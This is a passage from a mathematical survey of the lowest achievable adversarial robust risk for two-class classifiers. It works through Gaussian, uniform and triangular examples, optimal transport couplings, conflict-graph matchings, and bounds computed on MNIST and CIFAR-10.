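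The curve of the optimal robust risk is thus the separation function $S$ with its horizontal axis rescaled. In the running example, removing the class 0 examples below $2\varepsilon$, which make up a share $\varepsilon$ of all examples, separates the classes by $2\varepsilon$. $S$ stays at 0 until the separation reaches the minimum distance between the classes. Suppose that two classes are 1 apart except for 0.01% of all examples, which lie within 0.001 of the other class. The minimum distance is then at most 0.001, but the optimal robust risk is at most 0.01% at every budget below 0.5.

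The Lipschitz classifier needs exact distances to both supports, which a learner does not have. Głuch and Urbanke start instead from any accurate classifier and cut the space at random into small cells. Their new classifier gives each cell the label that the original one gives to most of the data there. If the classes are further apart than the diameter of a cell, each cell contains data from only one class, and the new classifier's ordinary risk is at most twice the original's. An example is robust if its ball stays within its cell. In $d$ dimensions, the expected robust risk of the new classifier is at most

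$$2S\!\left(\frac{d\,\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) + 2R_0 + O(\alpha),$$

where $R_0$ is the ordinary risk of the original classifier and $\alpha$ is a number that one can choose. To keep the last term small, this guarantee needs classes separated by about $d/\alpha$ budgets, whereas a robust classifier already exists when they are two budgets apart. For 784 pixels and $\alpha=0.1$, that is 7,840 budgets. The requirement is lower when the data lie near a surface of few dimensions, because the dimension of that surface then replaces $d$.

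## Solving the problem exactly for known distributions

For a few families of distributions, one can work out the lowest robust risk by hand. There are infinitely many couplings and classifiers, but a guessed pair is easy to check. Any coupling gives an upper bound on $D_\varepsilon$ and any classifier gives a lower bound, so if the two bounds are equal, both guesses are optimal. Pydi and Jog solve all their examples this way and remark that the classifier is usually easy to guess, while the coupling is the hard part.

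### Two normal distributions with the same variance

Let class 0 be normal with mean $\mu_0$ and class 1 normal with a larger mean $\mu_1$, both with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\Delta=(\mu_1-\mu_0)/2$ be half the gap between the means, and let $Q(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$.

The natural guess for the classifier is a threshold halfway between the means. The adversary can push a class 0 example over the threshold if the example lies more than $\Delta-\varepsilon$ above the class mean, which happens with probability $Q((\Delta-\varepsilon)/\sigma)$. By symmetry, the probability is the same for class 1, so it is also the robust risk.

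For the coupling, pair each class 0 example $x$ with a class 1 example at $x+2\varepsilon$, as far as the two densities allow. These pairs cost nothing. Their total mass is the integral of the smaller of $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x+2\varepsilon)$, which is the mass shared by two normal curves whose means are $2\Delta-2\varepsilon$ apart. The curves cross halfway between their means, so they share $2Q((\Delta-\varepsilon)/\sigma)$. Pairing the remaining mass arbitrarily gives $D_\varepsilon\le1-2Q((\Delta-\varepsilon)/\sigma)$, which matches the classifier. Therefore

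$$R^*_\varepsilon = Q\!\left(\frac{\Delta-\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) \qquad (\varepsilon<\Delta).$$

For two Gaussian classes with means −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest risk is $Q(1)=0.159$ without an adversary and $Q(0.5)=0.309$ with an adversary whose budget is 0.5.

Once the budget reaches $\Delta$, pairing every $x$ with $x+2\Delta$ has zero transport cost, so $D_\varepsilon$ is 0 and the lowest risk is 1/2. A constant classifier achieves this risk, while the halfway threshold now has a risk above 1/2. The best classifier therefore changes abruptly from the halfway threshold to a constant, although the lowest risk changes continuously.

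A Wasserstein distance on the line would use the monotone coupling instead of the shift by $2\varepsilon$. The monotone coupling pairs the lowest examples of one class with the lowest of the other, and so on upwards. For means 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 1 and a budget of 0.1, it puts every pair 1 apart, which is more than $2\varepsilon=0.2$, so its transport cost is 1. The true value is $D_\varepsilon=1-2Q(0.4)=0.31$. Shifting by 0.2 leaves some mass without a nearby partner but pairs the rest at zero cost. For distributions with densities, however, Pydi and Jog prove that the monotone coupling attains $D_\varepsilon$ when $D_\varepsilon$ is 0. One can then test for a risk of 1/2 by checking that the two classes never differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ at the same percentile.

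### Many dimensions and any symmetric attack

Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem for normal distributions in $d$ dimensions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Any two normal distributions with the same covariance take this form after a shift of the origin. The adversary may add any vector $z$ with $\|z\|\le\varepsilon$. The norm can be any defined by a closed, convex set that is symmetric about the origin, such as $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$.

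The adversary's plan is simple. It adds the same vector $-z$ to every class 1 example and $z$ to every class 0 example, so the means move to $\mu-z$ and $-(\mu-z)$ while the covariance stays the same. How hard it then is to tell the classes apart depends only on the length of $\mu-z$ measured in standard deviations,

$$\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

The total variation between the shifted classes is $1-2Q(\|\mu-z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}})$. The adversary wants this length to be as small as possible, which leads to a convex programme:

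$$\alpha = \min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\|\mu-z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}, \qquad R^*_\varepsilon = Q(\alpha).$$

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) studies how many samples one needs to learn the classifier. It also restates the theorem in this compact form.

One can construct a coupling by shifting the two classes in opposite directions by the best vector $z^*$, pairing the mass that then overlaps, and shifting it back. The two points in each of these pairs are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so $D_\varepsilon\le1-2Q(\alpha)$.

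The matching classifier is linear. It gives label 1 when the score $w^\top x$ is positive, with weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z^*).$$

Among all vectors within the budget, $z^*$ changes this score the most. If another vector $z$ had a larger $w^\top z$, moving $z^*$ slightly towards it would bring $z^*$ closer to $\mu$, so $z^*$ would not be the minimiser. The worst attack therefore lowers the average score of class 1 from $w^\top\mu$ to $w^\top(\mu-z^*)=\alpha^2$. The standard deviation of the score is $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}=\alpha$. An example of class 1 is thus wrong under attack with probability $Q(\alpha^2/\alpha)=Q(\alpha)$, and the same holds for class 0. The coupling and the classifier agree, so no neural network or other curved boundary can beat this linear classifier. (If the budget is large enough to reach $\mu$ itself, $\alpha$ is 0 and a constant classifier is optimal.)

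For identity covariance and an $\ell_2$ adversary, the best shift points toward the origin, and $\alpha=\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon$. This is the one-dimensional result applied along the line through the two means. Pydi and Jog later use it for data sets smoothed with Gaussian noise.

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

With identity covariance and an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, the programme splits into a separate problem for each coordinate. The adversary moves each coordinate of the mean towards 0 by $\varepsilon$, or all the way to 0 if its absolute value is less than $\varepsilon$. For non-negative coordinates, the best shift is $z_i=\min(\mu_i,\varepsilon)$ and the weights are $w_i=\mu_i-\min(\mu_i,\varepsilon)$, an operation statisticians call soft thresholding.

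Suppose $\mu$ has one coordinate of 1.5 and a hundred coordinates of 0.2. Its squared length is $1.5^2+100\times0.2^2=6.25$, so its length is 2.5 and the Bayes risk is $Q(2.5)=0.6\%$. The weak coordinates together contribute 4 of the 6.25, more than the strong one does.

At a budget of 0.2, the adversary can make the two classes identical in all hundred weak coordinates. The optimal classifier therefore uses only the strong coordinate, whose mean the adversary reduces to 1.3, and the lowest robust risk is $Q(1.3)=9.7\%$.

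The classifier that is best without an adversary uses the weights $w=\mu$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers its average score for class 1 by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights, from 6.25 to $6.25-0.2\times21.5=1.95$. The standard deviation of the score is 2.5, so the robust risk is $Q(1.95/2.5)=Q(0.78)=21.8\%$. The attack cancels the 4 that the weak coordinates add to the average score, so under attack they add only noise.

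| Budget | Lowest robust risk | Ordinary error of the robust classifier | Robust risk of the classifier with $w=\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 4.3% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.15 | 7.5% | 1.8% | 11.3% |
| 0.2 | 9.7% | 6.7% | 21.8% |
| 0.3 | 11.5% | 6.7% | 53.2% |

At a budget of 0.2, the robust classifier's ordinary error on unperturbed data is $Q(1.5)=6.7\%$, about ten times the Bayes risk, because it no longer uses weak features that are informative without perturbation. The ordinary error stays at 6.7% for larger budgets because there are no more weak features to drop. The classifier with $w=\mu$ does worse than random guessing against perturbations with a budget of 0.3.

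Bhagoji and colleagues think this explains "non-robust features", which help classification but can be erased by an adversary. They attribute these features to a mismatch between the adversary's norm and the geometry of the data, and note that Ilyas and colleagues independently made a similar observation. An earlier model by Tsipras and colleagues combines one feature that usually predicts the label with many weakly informative ones. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) find that soft thresholding is consistent with that model because it discards the weak features.

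How the signal is spread over the coordinates can matter more than its strength. Dan and colleagues compare two problems with identity covariance and means of length 6. In one, all $d$ coordinates of $\mu$ equal $6/\sqrt d$; in the other, a single coordinate is 6 and the rest are 0. Both have a Bayes risk of $Q(6)$, about one in a billion. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary with a budget of $6/\sqrt d$ erases the first signal, so the lowest robust risk is 1/2, but it only reduces the second signal to $6-6/\sqrt d$. For $d=784$, the budget is 0.21, and the lowest robust risk in the second problem is still below one in a hundred million.

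### When robustness costs accuracy

The trade-off disappears if one classifier is optimal both with and without the adversary. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that this happens when the adversary's norm is $\|\cdot\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, the norm defined by the data's covariance. The adversary's best shift is then proportional to $\mu$, so it shortens the mean without changing its direction, and the same classifier is optimal at every budget. In the example, the data have identity covariance, so the matching norm is $\ell_2$. An $\ell_2$ adversary with a budget of 0.2 raises the lowest possible risk only from 0.6% to $Q(2.3)=1.1\%$, and the weights $w=\mu$ remain optimal.

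In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) show that, for an $\ell_\infty$ adversary and a diagonal covariance, the trade-off vanishes exactly when all non-zero coordinates of $\mu$ have the same absolute value and that value is at least $\varepsilon$. Soft thresholding then reduces them all equally. They consider such symmetry unimaginable in practice, so there should usually be some trade-off.

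It can be small, however. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that for small budgets the robust classifier's extra ordinary error grows at most with the square of the budget. For identity covariance and a mean without zero coordinates, the bound is

$$Q\!\left(\|\mu\|_2-\frac{2C\varepsilon^2}{\|\mu\|_2}\right)-Q(\|\mu\|_2), \qquad C=d-\frac{\|\mu\|_1^2}{\|\mu\|_2^2}.$$

$C$ is 0 when all coordinates have the same size and grows as they become more unequal. The loss is second-order because a small budget turns the weight vector only slightly away from its optimum.

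In the example with 101 coordinates, $C$ is 27.04. At a budget of 0.1, the bound allows 0.5 percentage points of extra error, and the actual extra error is 0.24 points. But the theorem covers this example only up to a budget of 0.145, and at 0.2 the extra error is 6.1 points. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers with near-perfect accuracy are possible in principle for suitably small budgets. In this example, the budget has to be small compared with the weak features that carry much of the signal.

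### When one normal class is more common

Unequal priors create a trade-off even when the norms match. Take one-dimensional classes with means $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ and a standard deviation of 1. The adversary again shifts each mean towards the other by $\varepsilon$, and the best threshold is the one that suits the shifted classes:

$$t = \frac{\ln(\pi_0/\pi_1)}{2(\Delta-\varepsilon)}.$$

With equal priors the logarithm is 0 and the threshold stays in the middle. Otherwise the threshold moves towards the rarer class, and moves further as the budget grows. Dobriban and colleagues prove that this kind of classifier is optimal in any dimension for an $\ell_2$ adversary. Their proof uses Gaussian isoperimetry, the fact that among all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution with identity covariance, a half-space gains the least probability when enlarged by a fixed distance.

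For $\Delta=1$, a prior of 0.8 for class 0 and a budget of 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.69, best without an adversary | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Threshold 1.39, best at a budget of 0.5 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always label 0 | 20% | 20% |

The threshold that is best without an adversary does worse under attack than a classifier that ignores the input. Dobriban and colleagues stress that this conflict between standard and robust accuracy comes from the distributions themselves, so more data, more computation or a different training method cannot remove it.

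Class imbalance lowers the Bayes risk, which is highest when the classes are balanced, but it can raise the ordinary error of the robust classifier. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that this error can have a local minimum at balanced classes, and for two one-dimensional classes this happens when the budget exceeds $\Delta/2$. With $\Delta=1$ and a budget of 0.8, the robust classifier has an ordinary error of 15.9% on balanced classes. If class 0 has a prior of 0.6, the Bayes risk falls to 15.4%, but the robust threshold moves to 1.01 and the robust classifier's ordinary error rises to 21.5%.

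### Two normal distributions with different variances

Suppose that both classes have mean 0, but class 1 has variance 4 and class 0 has variance 1. The wider class dominates far from 0 and the narrower one near 0, so a sensible classifier gives label 0 between $-m$ and $m$ and label 1 outside. A class 1 example is safe if it lies beyond $m+\varepsilon$ on either side. A class 0 example is at risk if it lies beyond $m-\varepsilon$. The risk is therefore

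$$R_\varepsilon = \tfrac12 - Q\!\left(\frac{m+\varepsilon}{2}\right) + Q(m-\varepsilon),$$

and it is lowest where $p_1(m+\varepsilon)=p_0(m-\varepsilon)$. For these variances, taking logarithms turns the condition into the quadratic equation $3m^2-10\varepsilon m+3\varepsilon^2=8\ln2$.

| Budget | Threshold $m$ | Lowest robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 0.339 |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | 0.408 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.455 |
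| 1 | 3.57 | 0.494 |

Unlike in the case of equal variances, the risk never reaches 1/2, because at any budget the wider class has more examples far out than the narrower class has within reach of them. For the same reason, $W_\infty$ between the two classes is infinite. Ordinary and robust risk also trade off, even though the priors are equal. At a budget of 0.25, the robust threshold of 1.82 has an ordinary error of 0.353, above the Bayes risk of 0.339, and the Bayes threshold of 1.36 has a robust risk of 0.423.

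Pydi and Jog prove that this classifier is optimal by constructing a coupling that divides each class into five intervals: a centre, a ring on either side, and two tails. At a budget of 0.25, paired points may be up to 0.5 apart. The table gives the mass in each region, with both sides combined.

| Region | Class 1 (wide) | Class 0 (narrow) | Mass paired at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | beyond 2.07: 0.301 | beyond 1.57: 0.117 | 0.117 |
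| Rings | 0.50 to 2.07: 0.503 | 0.50 to 1.57: 0.503 | 0.503 |
| Centre | within 0.50: 0.196 | within 0.50: 0.380 | 0.196 |

In the tails, each class 0 example moves outwards by 0.5. Class 1 has enough mass there to match the moved examples, because class 0's density at 1.57 equals class 1's density at 2.07, and class 1 has the heavier tail. In the centre, class 1 has the lower density everywhere, so all its mass can stay where it is.

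The rings need the most care. Pydi and Jog choose their inner edge, here 0.50, so that the two classes have equal mass in them, and then couple this mass monotonically. The two points in a pair coincide at the inner edge and are exactly 0.5 apart at the outer edge. Pydi and Jog compare the two cumulative distribution functions to show that no pair in between is more than 0.5 apart.

The paired mass is 0.816. The unpaired 0.184, made up of class 1 examples in the tails and class 0 examples in the centre, is an upper bound on $D_\varepsilon$. The classifier's risk of 0.408 gives the same value as a lower bound, since $\tfrac12(1-0.184)=0.408$.

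When the means differ too, the two ends of the interval with label 0 satisfy separate equations of the same form, and a similar five-interval coupling shows that the classifier is optimal. This covers the earlier example from García Trillos and Murray, with means 0 and 2. Unlike their result, Pydi and Jog's theorem has no upper limit on the budget.

### Uniform and triangular classes

Let class 1 be uniform on an interval $I$ and class 0 uniform on an interval $J$ that is at least as long. The optimal classifier gives label 1 on $I$ and everything within $\varepsilon$ of it. All of class 1 is then safe, and the adversary can cause errors only on class 0 examples within $2\varepsilon$ of $I$, so

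$$R^*_\varepsilon = \tfrac12P_0(I^{2\varepsilon}).$$

Pydi and Jog's theorem omits the factor 1/2, although their proof arrives at $D_\varepsilon=1-P_0(I^{2\varepsilon})$, which implies it. The factor is necessary because $P_0(I^{2\varepsilon})$ is 1 when the two classes are identical. Without the factor, the lowest risk would then be 1, but with equal priors it cannot exceed 1/2.

For example, suppose $I$ is [1, 2], $J$ is [0, 4], and the budget is 0.25. Half of class 0 lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so the lowest risk is 1/4. A coupling confirms this. The class 0 mass between 1.17 and 1.83 stays in place. On the right, class 1 has mass 1/6 between 1.83 and 2, and class 0 has the same mass between 1.83 and 2.5. Pairing these monotonically keeps every pair within 0.5. The left side is the mirror image. In total, half of the mass is paired at zero transport cost, as the risk of 1/4 requires.

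The written proof uses a different pairing when the shorter interval lies well inside the longer one. It spreads class 1 mass near each end of $I$ over everything from the midpoint of $I$ outwards, which moves some mass too far when the budget is small. At a budget of 0.05, it would pair 1.85 with 1.5, although paired points can be at most 0.1 apart. The monotone pairing with a fixed centre, shown in the illustration to the proof, avoids this problem.

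The case of the point and the interval is the limit as $I$ shrinks to the point 0, and the formula again gives a risk of $\varepsilon$.

Triangular distributions, whose density rises in a straight line to a peak and falls again, behave much like normal ones with different variances. If the narrower triangle sits well inside the wider one, the best classifier assigns an interval to the narrower class. If their centres are further apart, a single threshold is best. Pydi and Jog prove both cases with couplings like the ones above, for budgets small compared with the triangles' widths.

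If class 1 has its peak at 0 and extends from −1 to 1, and class 0 has the same centre but extends from −2 to 2, the densities are $1-|x|$ and $\tfrac12-\tfrac14|x|$. Label 1 then belongs between $-r$ and $r$, where $p_1(r-\varepsilon)=p_0(r+\varepsilon)$. Solving this gives $r=\tfrac23+\tfrac53\varepsilon$, and adding up the errors gives

$$R^*_\varepsilon = \tfrac12-\tfrac16(1-2\varepsilon)^2 \qquad (0\le\varepsilon\le\tfrac12).$$

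The risk is 1/3 without an adversary, 0.458 at a budget of 0.25, and 1/2 at a budget of 0.5. With a budget of 0.5, the adversary can move the outermost class 0 examples, at −2 and 2, halfway to the ends of the narrower triangle, and the monotone coupling matches all the mass of one class to mass of the other at most 1 away.

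## Computing the lowest robust risk of a two-class data set

In a data set, each class is a finite list of examples that all have the same probability. A computer can then find the lowest robust risk exactly, without anyone having to guess a classifier or a coupling:

1. Compute the distance between every class 1 example and every class 0 example.
2. Join two examples of different classes if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. This gives the conflict graph.
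3. Find a maximum matching, which is the largest set of joined pairs in which no example occurs twice.
4. Divide the number of pairs by the total number of examples.

If $M$ is the maximum matching and the classes have $n_0$ and $n_1$ examples, then

$$R^*_\varepsilon = \frac{|M|}{n_0+n_1}.$$

The result is exact for the data set, though the population behind it may have a different lowest risk.

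Let class 1 contain the points 0, 1, 2 and 6, let class 0 contain the points 1.5, 2.5, 5 and 9, and let the budget be 0.5. Two examples from different classes then conflict if they are at most 1 apart. The table gives the distances, with class 1 in the rows and class 0 in the columns.

| | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
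| 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 3 |

There are four conflicts: 1 with 1.5, 2 with 1.5, 2 with 2.5, and 6 with 5. We can match 1 with 1.5, 2 with 2.5, and 6 with 5. A fourth pair is impossible because 0 and 9 have no conflicts. The maximum matching therefore has three pairs, and the lowest robust risk is 3/8.

### Why the matching gives the exact risk

As in the proof of the transport formula, a classifier can be robustly correct on at most one of two conflicting examples. The examples on which the adversary can cause an error therefore form a vertex cover, a set that contains at least one end of every edge in the graph. The number of these examples is at least the size of the smallest vertex cover.

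Conversely, every vertex cover gives us a classifier. No two examples outside the cover conflict, so we can apply Głuch and Urbanke's construction to them. It assigns label 1 only to the $\varepsilon$-balls around the class 1 examples outside the cover, and only examples in the cover can then add to the robust risk. The lowest robust risk is therefore the size of a minimum vertex cover divided by the number of examples.

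Kőnig's theorem states that in a bipartite graph, where every edge joins examples from different classes, a minimum vertex cover has as many examples as a maximum matching has pairs. The cover cannot be smaller, because the pairs in a matching share no examples and the cover needs at least one example from each pair.

A search finds a cover of the same size as the maximum matching. It starts from all class 1 examples that have no partner in the matching, follows every conflict to class 0, returns to class 1 along the matched pairs, and repeats this until it reaches nothing new. The cover consists of the class 1 examples that the search did not reach and the class 0 examples that it did. These class 1 examples all have partners because the search starts from every one without a partner, and these class 0 examples do because otherwise we could enlarge the matching. No matched pair has both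 members in the cover, so the cover and the matching have the same size.

In the example, the search starts from 0, which has no conflicts, so it stops at once and gives the cover 1, 2 and 6. This is one of six minimum covers. Another is 1.5, 2 and 5, and giving up those points leaves 0, 1 and 6 in class 1 and 2.5 and 9 in class 0. The classifier then predicts class 1 from −0.5 to 1.5 and from 5.5 to 6.5, and it is correct on all five remaining points under attack.

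Both covers lead to a robust risk of 3/8, but without an attack, the classifier that gives up 1.5, 2 and 5 makes two errors and the one that gives up 1, 2 and 6 makes three. The first classifier misclassifies 5 only when the adversary moves it. No point belongs to all six covers, so the graph determines how many examples to give up but not which ones.

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) uses the same pruning to prepare training data for classifiers such as nearest neighbours. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only the remaining examples also reaches the lowest risk, because a remaining example that the adversary moves by at most $\varepsilon$ is still more than $\varepsilon$ from every remaining example of the other class.

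Dohmatob uses the matching to construct an optimal attack. In the example, the midpoint attack moves the three pairs to 1.25, 2.25 and 5.5.

A coupling, unlike a matching, may split the mass of one example among several partners. Splitting has no advantage when both classes have the same number of examples. Pydi and Jog point out that the transport problem then reduces to an assignment problem, in which every example gets exactly one partner. In the worked example, the best assignment adds the pair 0 and 9, which has a cost of 1. The other three pairs have a cost of 0, so $D_\varepsilon$ is 1/4 and the risk is $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac14)=\tfrac38$.

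If the classes have different sizes, dividing by the total number of examples uses the class shares in the data as priors. Without the point 9, the risk would then be 3/7. To keep the priors equal, we instead give each class a total mass of 1/2 and find a maximum flow, which is a matching that may split mass. Each point in class 1 then has mass 1/8, and each point in class 0 has mass 1/6. The flow can use all the mass at 1, 2 and 6 but none at 0, so the risk is 3/8.

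### Assignment solvers and matching algorithms

In their 2019 experiments, Bhagoji and colleagues stored all cross-class distances in a matrix, replaced each with a weight of 0 or 1, and passed the matrix to the assignment solver in SciPy, a Python library. This method is easy to program, but the solver handles arbitrary weights, and its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the class size. For 5,000 examples per class, that is roughly 125 billion steps.

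A matching algorithm needs only the list of conflicts, and it enlarges a matching by finding augmenting paths. Suppose it has paired 2 with 1.5 and 6 with 5. No other conflict can be added, because 1 conflicts only with 1.5 and 2.5 only with 2, and both 1.5 and 2 are already paired. But there is a path of conflicts from 1 to 1.5 to 2 to 2.5. Replacing the middle pair, 1.5 and 2, with the two conflicts at the ends increases the matching from two pairs to three. When no augmenting path is left, the matching is as large as possible.

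The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds many of these paths in each round and runs in time of order $m\sqrt n$ on a graph with $n$ examples and $m$ conflicts. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* recommends it because conflict graphs are usually sparse when the budget is small and the classes are relatively well separated. Even if all 25 million pairs of examples conflicted, $m\sqrt n$ would be 2.5 billion, a fiftieth of the figure for the assignment solver.

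The graph stops being sparse at larger budgets. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, found that the share of cross-class pairs that conflict at a given $\ell_2$ budget hardly depends on the number of images. Doubling the number of images in each class therefore roughly quadruples the number of conflicts.

Computing the distances can take longer than the matching. With 5,000 images per class and 784 pixels per image, it requires about 20 billion subtractions, but the same distances can be used for every budget. A larger budget only adds conflicts, so a matching found for a smaller budget remains valid and can be the starting point for a larger one.

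One can also stop early, because any matching gives a lower bound on the lowest risk and any vertex cover gives an upper bound. A matching is called maximal if no conflict can be added to it. A maximal matching has at least half as many pairs as a maximum matching, but it need not be maximum itself, as the bad start above shows. Dohmatob writes "maximal matching" where his algorithm needs a maximum one.

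### Results on image data sets

Both groups that proved the transport formula in 2019 applied it to standard image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST items of clothing, CIFAR-10 small colour photographs, and SVHN digits from house numbers. Each collection has ten classes, so the experiments used two classes at a time.

| | Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019 | Pydi and Jog |
|---|---|---|
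| Data sets | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | The same three and SVHN |
| Classes | 3 and 7 | 3 and 5 |
| CIFAR-10 classes | Cats and horses | Cats and dogs |
| Images per class | 2,000 training images | 5,000, sampled at random for all but CIFAR-10 |
| Norms | $\ell_2$, with $\ell_\infty$ in an appendix | $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ |

Both groups report that other pairs of classes gave similar results. They present most of their results as curves rather than tables, but give several of the plotted values in the text.

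For CIFAR-10, Pydi and Jog found a lowest risk of zero at $\ell_\infty$ budgets up to 40/255, or 0.157 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so no cat image was within $\ell_\infty$ distance 80/255 of a dog image. For cats and horses, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the lowest risk rose above zero only at budgets above 0.2. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it was almost always zero below a budget of 0.5, which lets the adversary make any two images identical. For MNIST, this is probably because a 3 and a 7 nearly always differ in some pixel that is almost black in one image and almost white in the other, which puts the images almost 1 apart.

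The $\ell_2$ norm gives more informative curves. The 2021 experiments of Bhagoji and colleagues used 5,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7, which are digits in MNIST and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Their lower bound on the cross-entropy loss rose above zero at a budget of about 3 for MNIST and about 4 for CIFAR-10. The lowest robust risk must rise above zero at the same budgets, because both quantities are zero exactly when there are no conflicts. The closest 3 and 7 in MNIST are therefore about 6 apart, and the closest cat and horse in CIFAR-10 about 8. Pydi and Jog's finding that the risk for cats and dogs is zero at a budget of 3 is consistent with these results.

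The 2019 curves also show that it takes a much larger $\ell_2$ budget to force a risk of 1/2 on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated. This may seem odd, since cats and horses are harder to tell apart than a 3 and a 7. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and an MNIST image 784, so there are more coordinates in which two images can differ. The distance between images measures how much an adversary has to change, and a classifier can find well-separated classes hard to learn. (In these experiments, the networks' robust risk was above the lowest possible value at larger budgets.)

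Pydi and Jog also computed bounds for smoothed data, in which a normal distribution around each image replaces the image, which corresponds to training on noisy copies. They kept the matching between images and applied the formula for two normal classes to every matched pair. They found that when the standard deviation is half the mean distance between images of different classes, no classifier has a robust risk below 0.25 on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.

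Much of this error comes from the noise. Two images separated by the mean distance have a Bayes risk of $Q(1)=0.159$ after smoothing. Because $Q$ is convex for positive numbers, variation in the distances can only raise the average risk. Every classifier therefore has an error of at least 15.9% at this noise level, even without an adversary.

### The lowest cross-entropy loss

Neural networks are usually trained to minimise a surrogate loss, because the 0-1 error has no useful gradient. The most common surrogate is cross-entropy, $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues asked how low this loss can be under attack.

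The conflict graph stays the same, but each example $v$ now has a number $q_v$ between 0 and 1, the lowest probability of the correct label that the adversary can force. If $u$ and $v$ conflict, the adversary can move both to a common point, where the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1. Hence $q_u+q_v\le1$. Conversely, some classifier achieves any set of numbers that satisfies this condition for every conflict. With $N$ examples in total, the lowest loss is therefore

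$$L^*_\varepsilon = \min_q\ \frac1N\sum_v -\ln q_v \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad q_u+q_v\le1 \text{ for every conflict},\quad 0\le q_v\le1.$$

The 0-1 problem has the same constraints but maximises the average of the $q_v$, and the maximum is $1-R^*_\varepsilon$. (The 2021 paper writes this as a minimisation, which would set every $q_v$ to zero.) Some optimal solution to the 0-1 problem uses only the values 0 and 1, which means giving up on some examples completely. Under cross-entropy the loss on those examples would be $-\ln 0$, which is infinite, so the optimal classifier gives every example a positive probability. If two examples conflict only with each other, each gets a probability of 1/2 and a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.693$. A classifier that always answers 1/2 has a loss of $\ln 2$ on every example, so the lowest loss is never more than $\ln 2$.

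The eight points show how the two quantities can come apart.

| Budget, from | Conflicts | Pairs in the matching | Lowest robust risk | Lowest cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.347 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.520 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.594 |
| 1.25 | 7 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.594 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 4 | 1/2 | 0.693 |

At a budget of 0.75, the point 0 begins to conflict with 1.5, and 1 with 2.5. The robust risk stays at 3/8 because accepting errors at 1.5, 2.5 and 5 still removes every conflict. The cross-entropy loss rises because the classifier can no longer assign probability 1 to the correct class at 0.

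General-purpose convex solvers can solve this problem but are slow, so Bhagoji and colleagues wrote an algorithm that solves a series of maximum-flow problems instead. It starts by assigning each example a probability equal to its class's share of the examples. A flow calculation then either proves these probabilities optimal or splits the examples into two groups, and the algorithm repeats the process on each group.

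At a budget of 0.75, the initial guess is a probability of 1/2 for each of the eight points. The flow calculation rules this out because five points (0, 1, 2, 5 and 9) don't conflict with one another, and the guess would allow only four. The points then split into two groups. The first contains 0, 1 and 2 from class 1 and 1.5 and 2.5 from class 0, and its class shares, 3/5 and 2/5, are the optimal probabilities. The second contains 5, 6 and 9, and splits again into the pair 5 and 6, with a probability of 1/2 each, and 9 alone, with a probability of 1. The average loss is 0.594.

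On CIFAR-10, this algorithm was up to 3,000 times faster than the general solver, which took more than 10,000 seconds at every budget above 5.6. One can also recover the lowest robust risk from its output by giving each example its more probable label and assigning all ties to the same class.

For Fashion-MNIST, the lowest cross-entropy loss was 0.305 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.6 and 0.401 at a budget of 5. These values also limit the lowest robust risk. In each final group, the risk is the share $s$ of the smaller class, and the loss is the entropy $H(s)=-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)$. Since $H$ is concave, averaging over the groups gives

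$$2\ln2\cdot R^*_\varepsilon\ \le\ L^*_\varepsilon\ \le\ H(R^*_\varepsilon).$$

The lowest robust risk for Fashion-MNIST is therefore between 0.09 and 0.22 at a budget of 4.6, and between 0.14 and 0.29 at a budget of 5.

Bhagoji and colleagues also solve the problem for two normal classes with the same covariance. The adversary's best shift $z^*$ is the same as for the 0-1 error. With equal priors, the optimal probability of label 1 is

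$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-2(\mu-z^*)^\top\Sigma^{-1}x\big)}.$$

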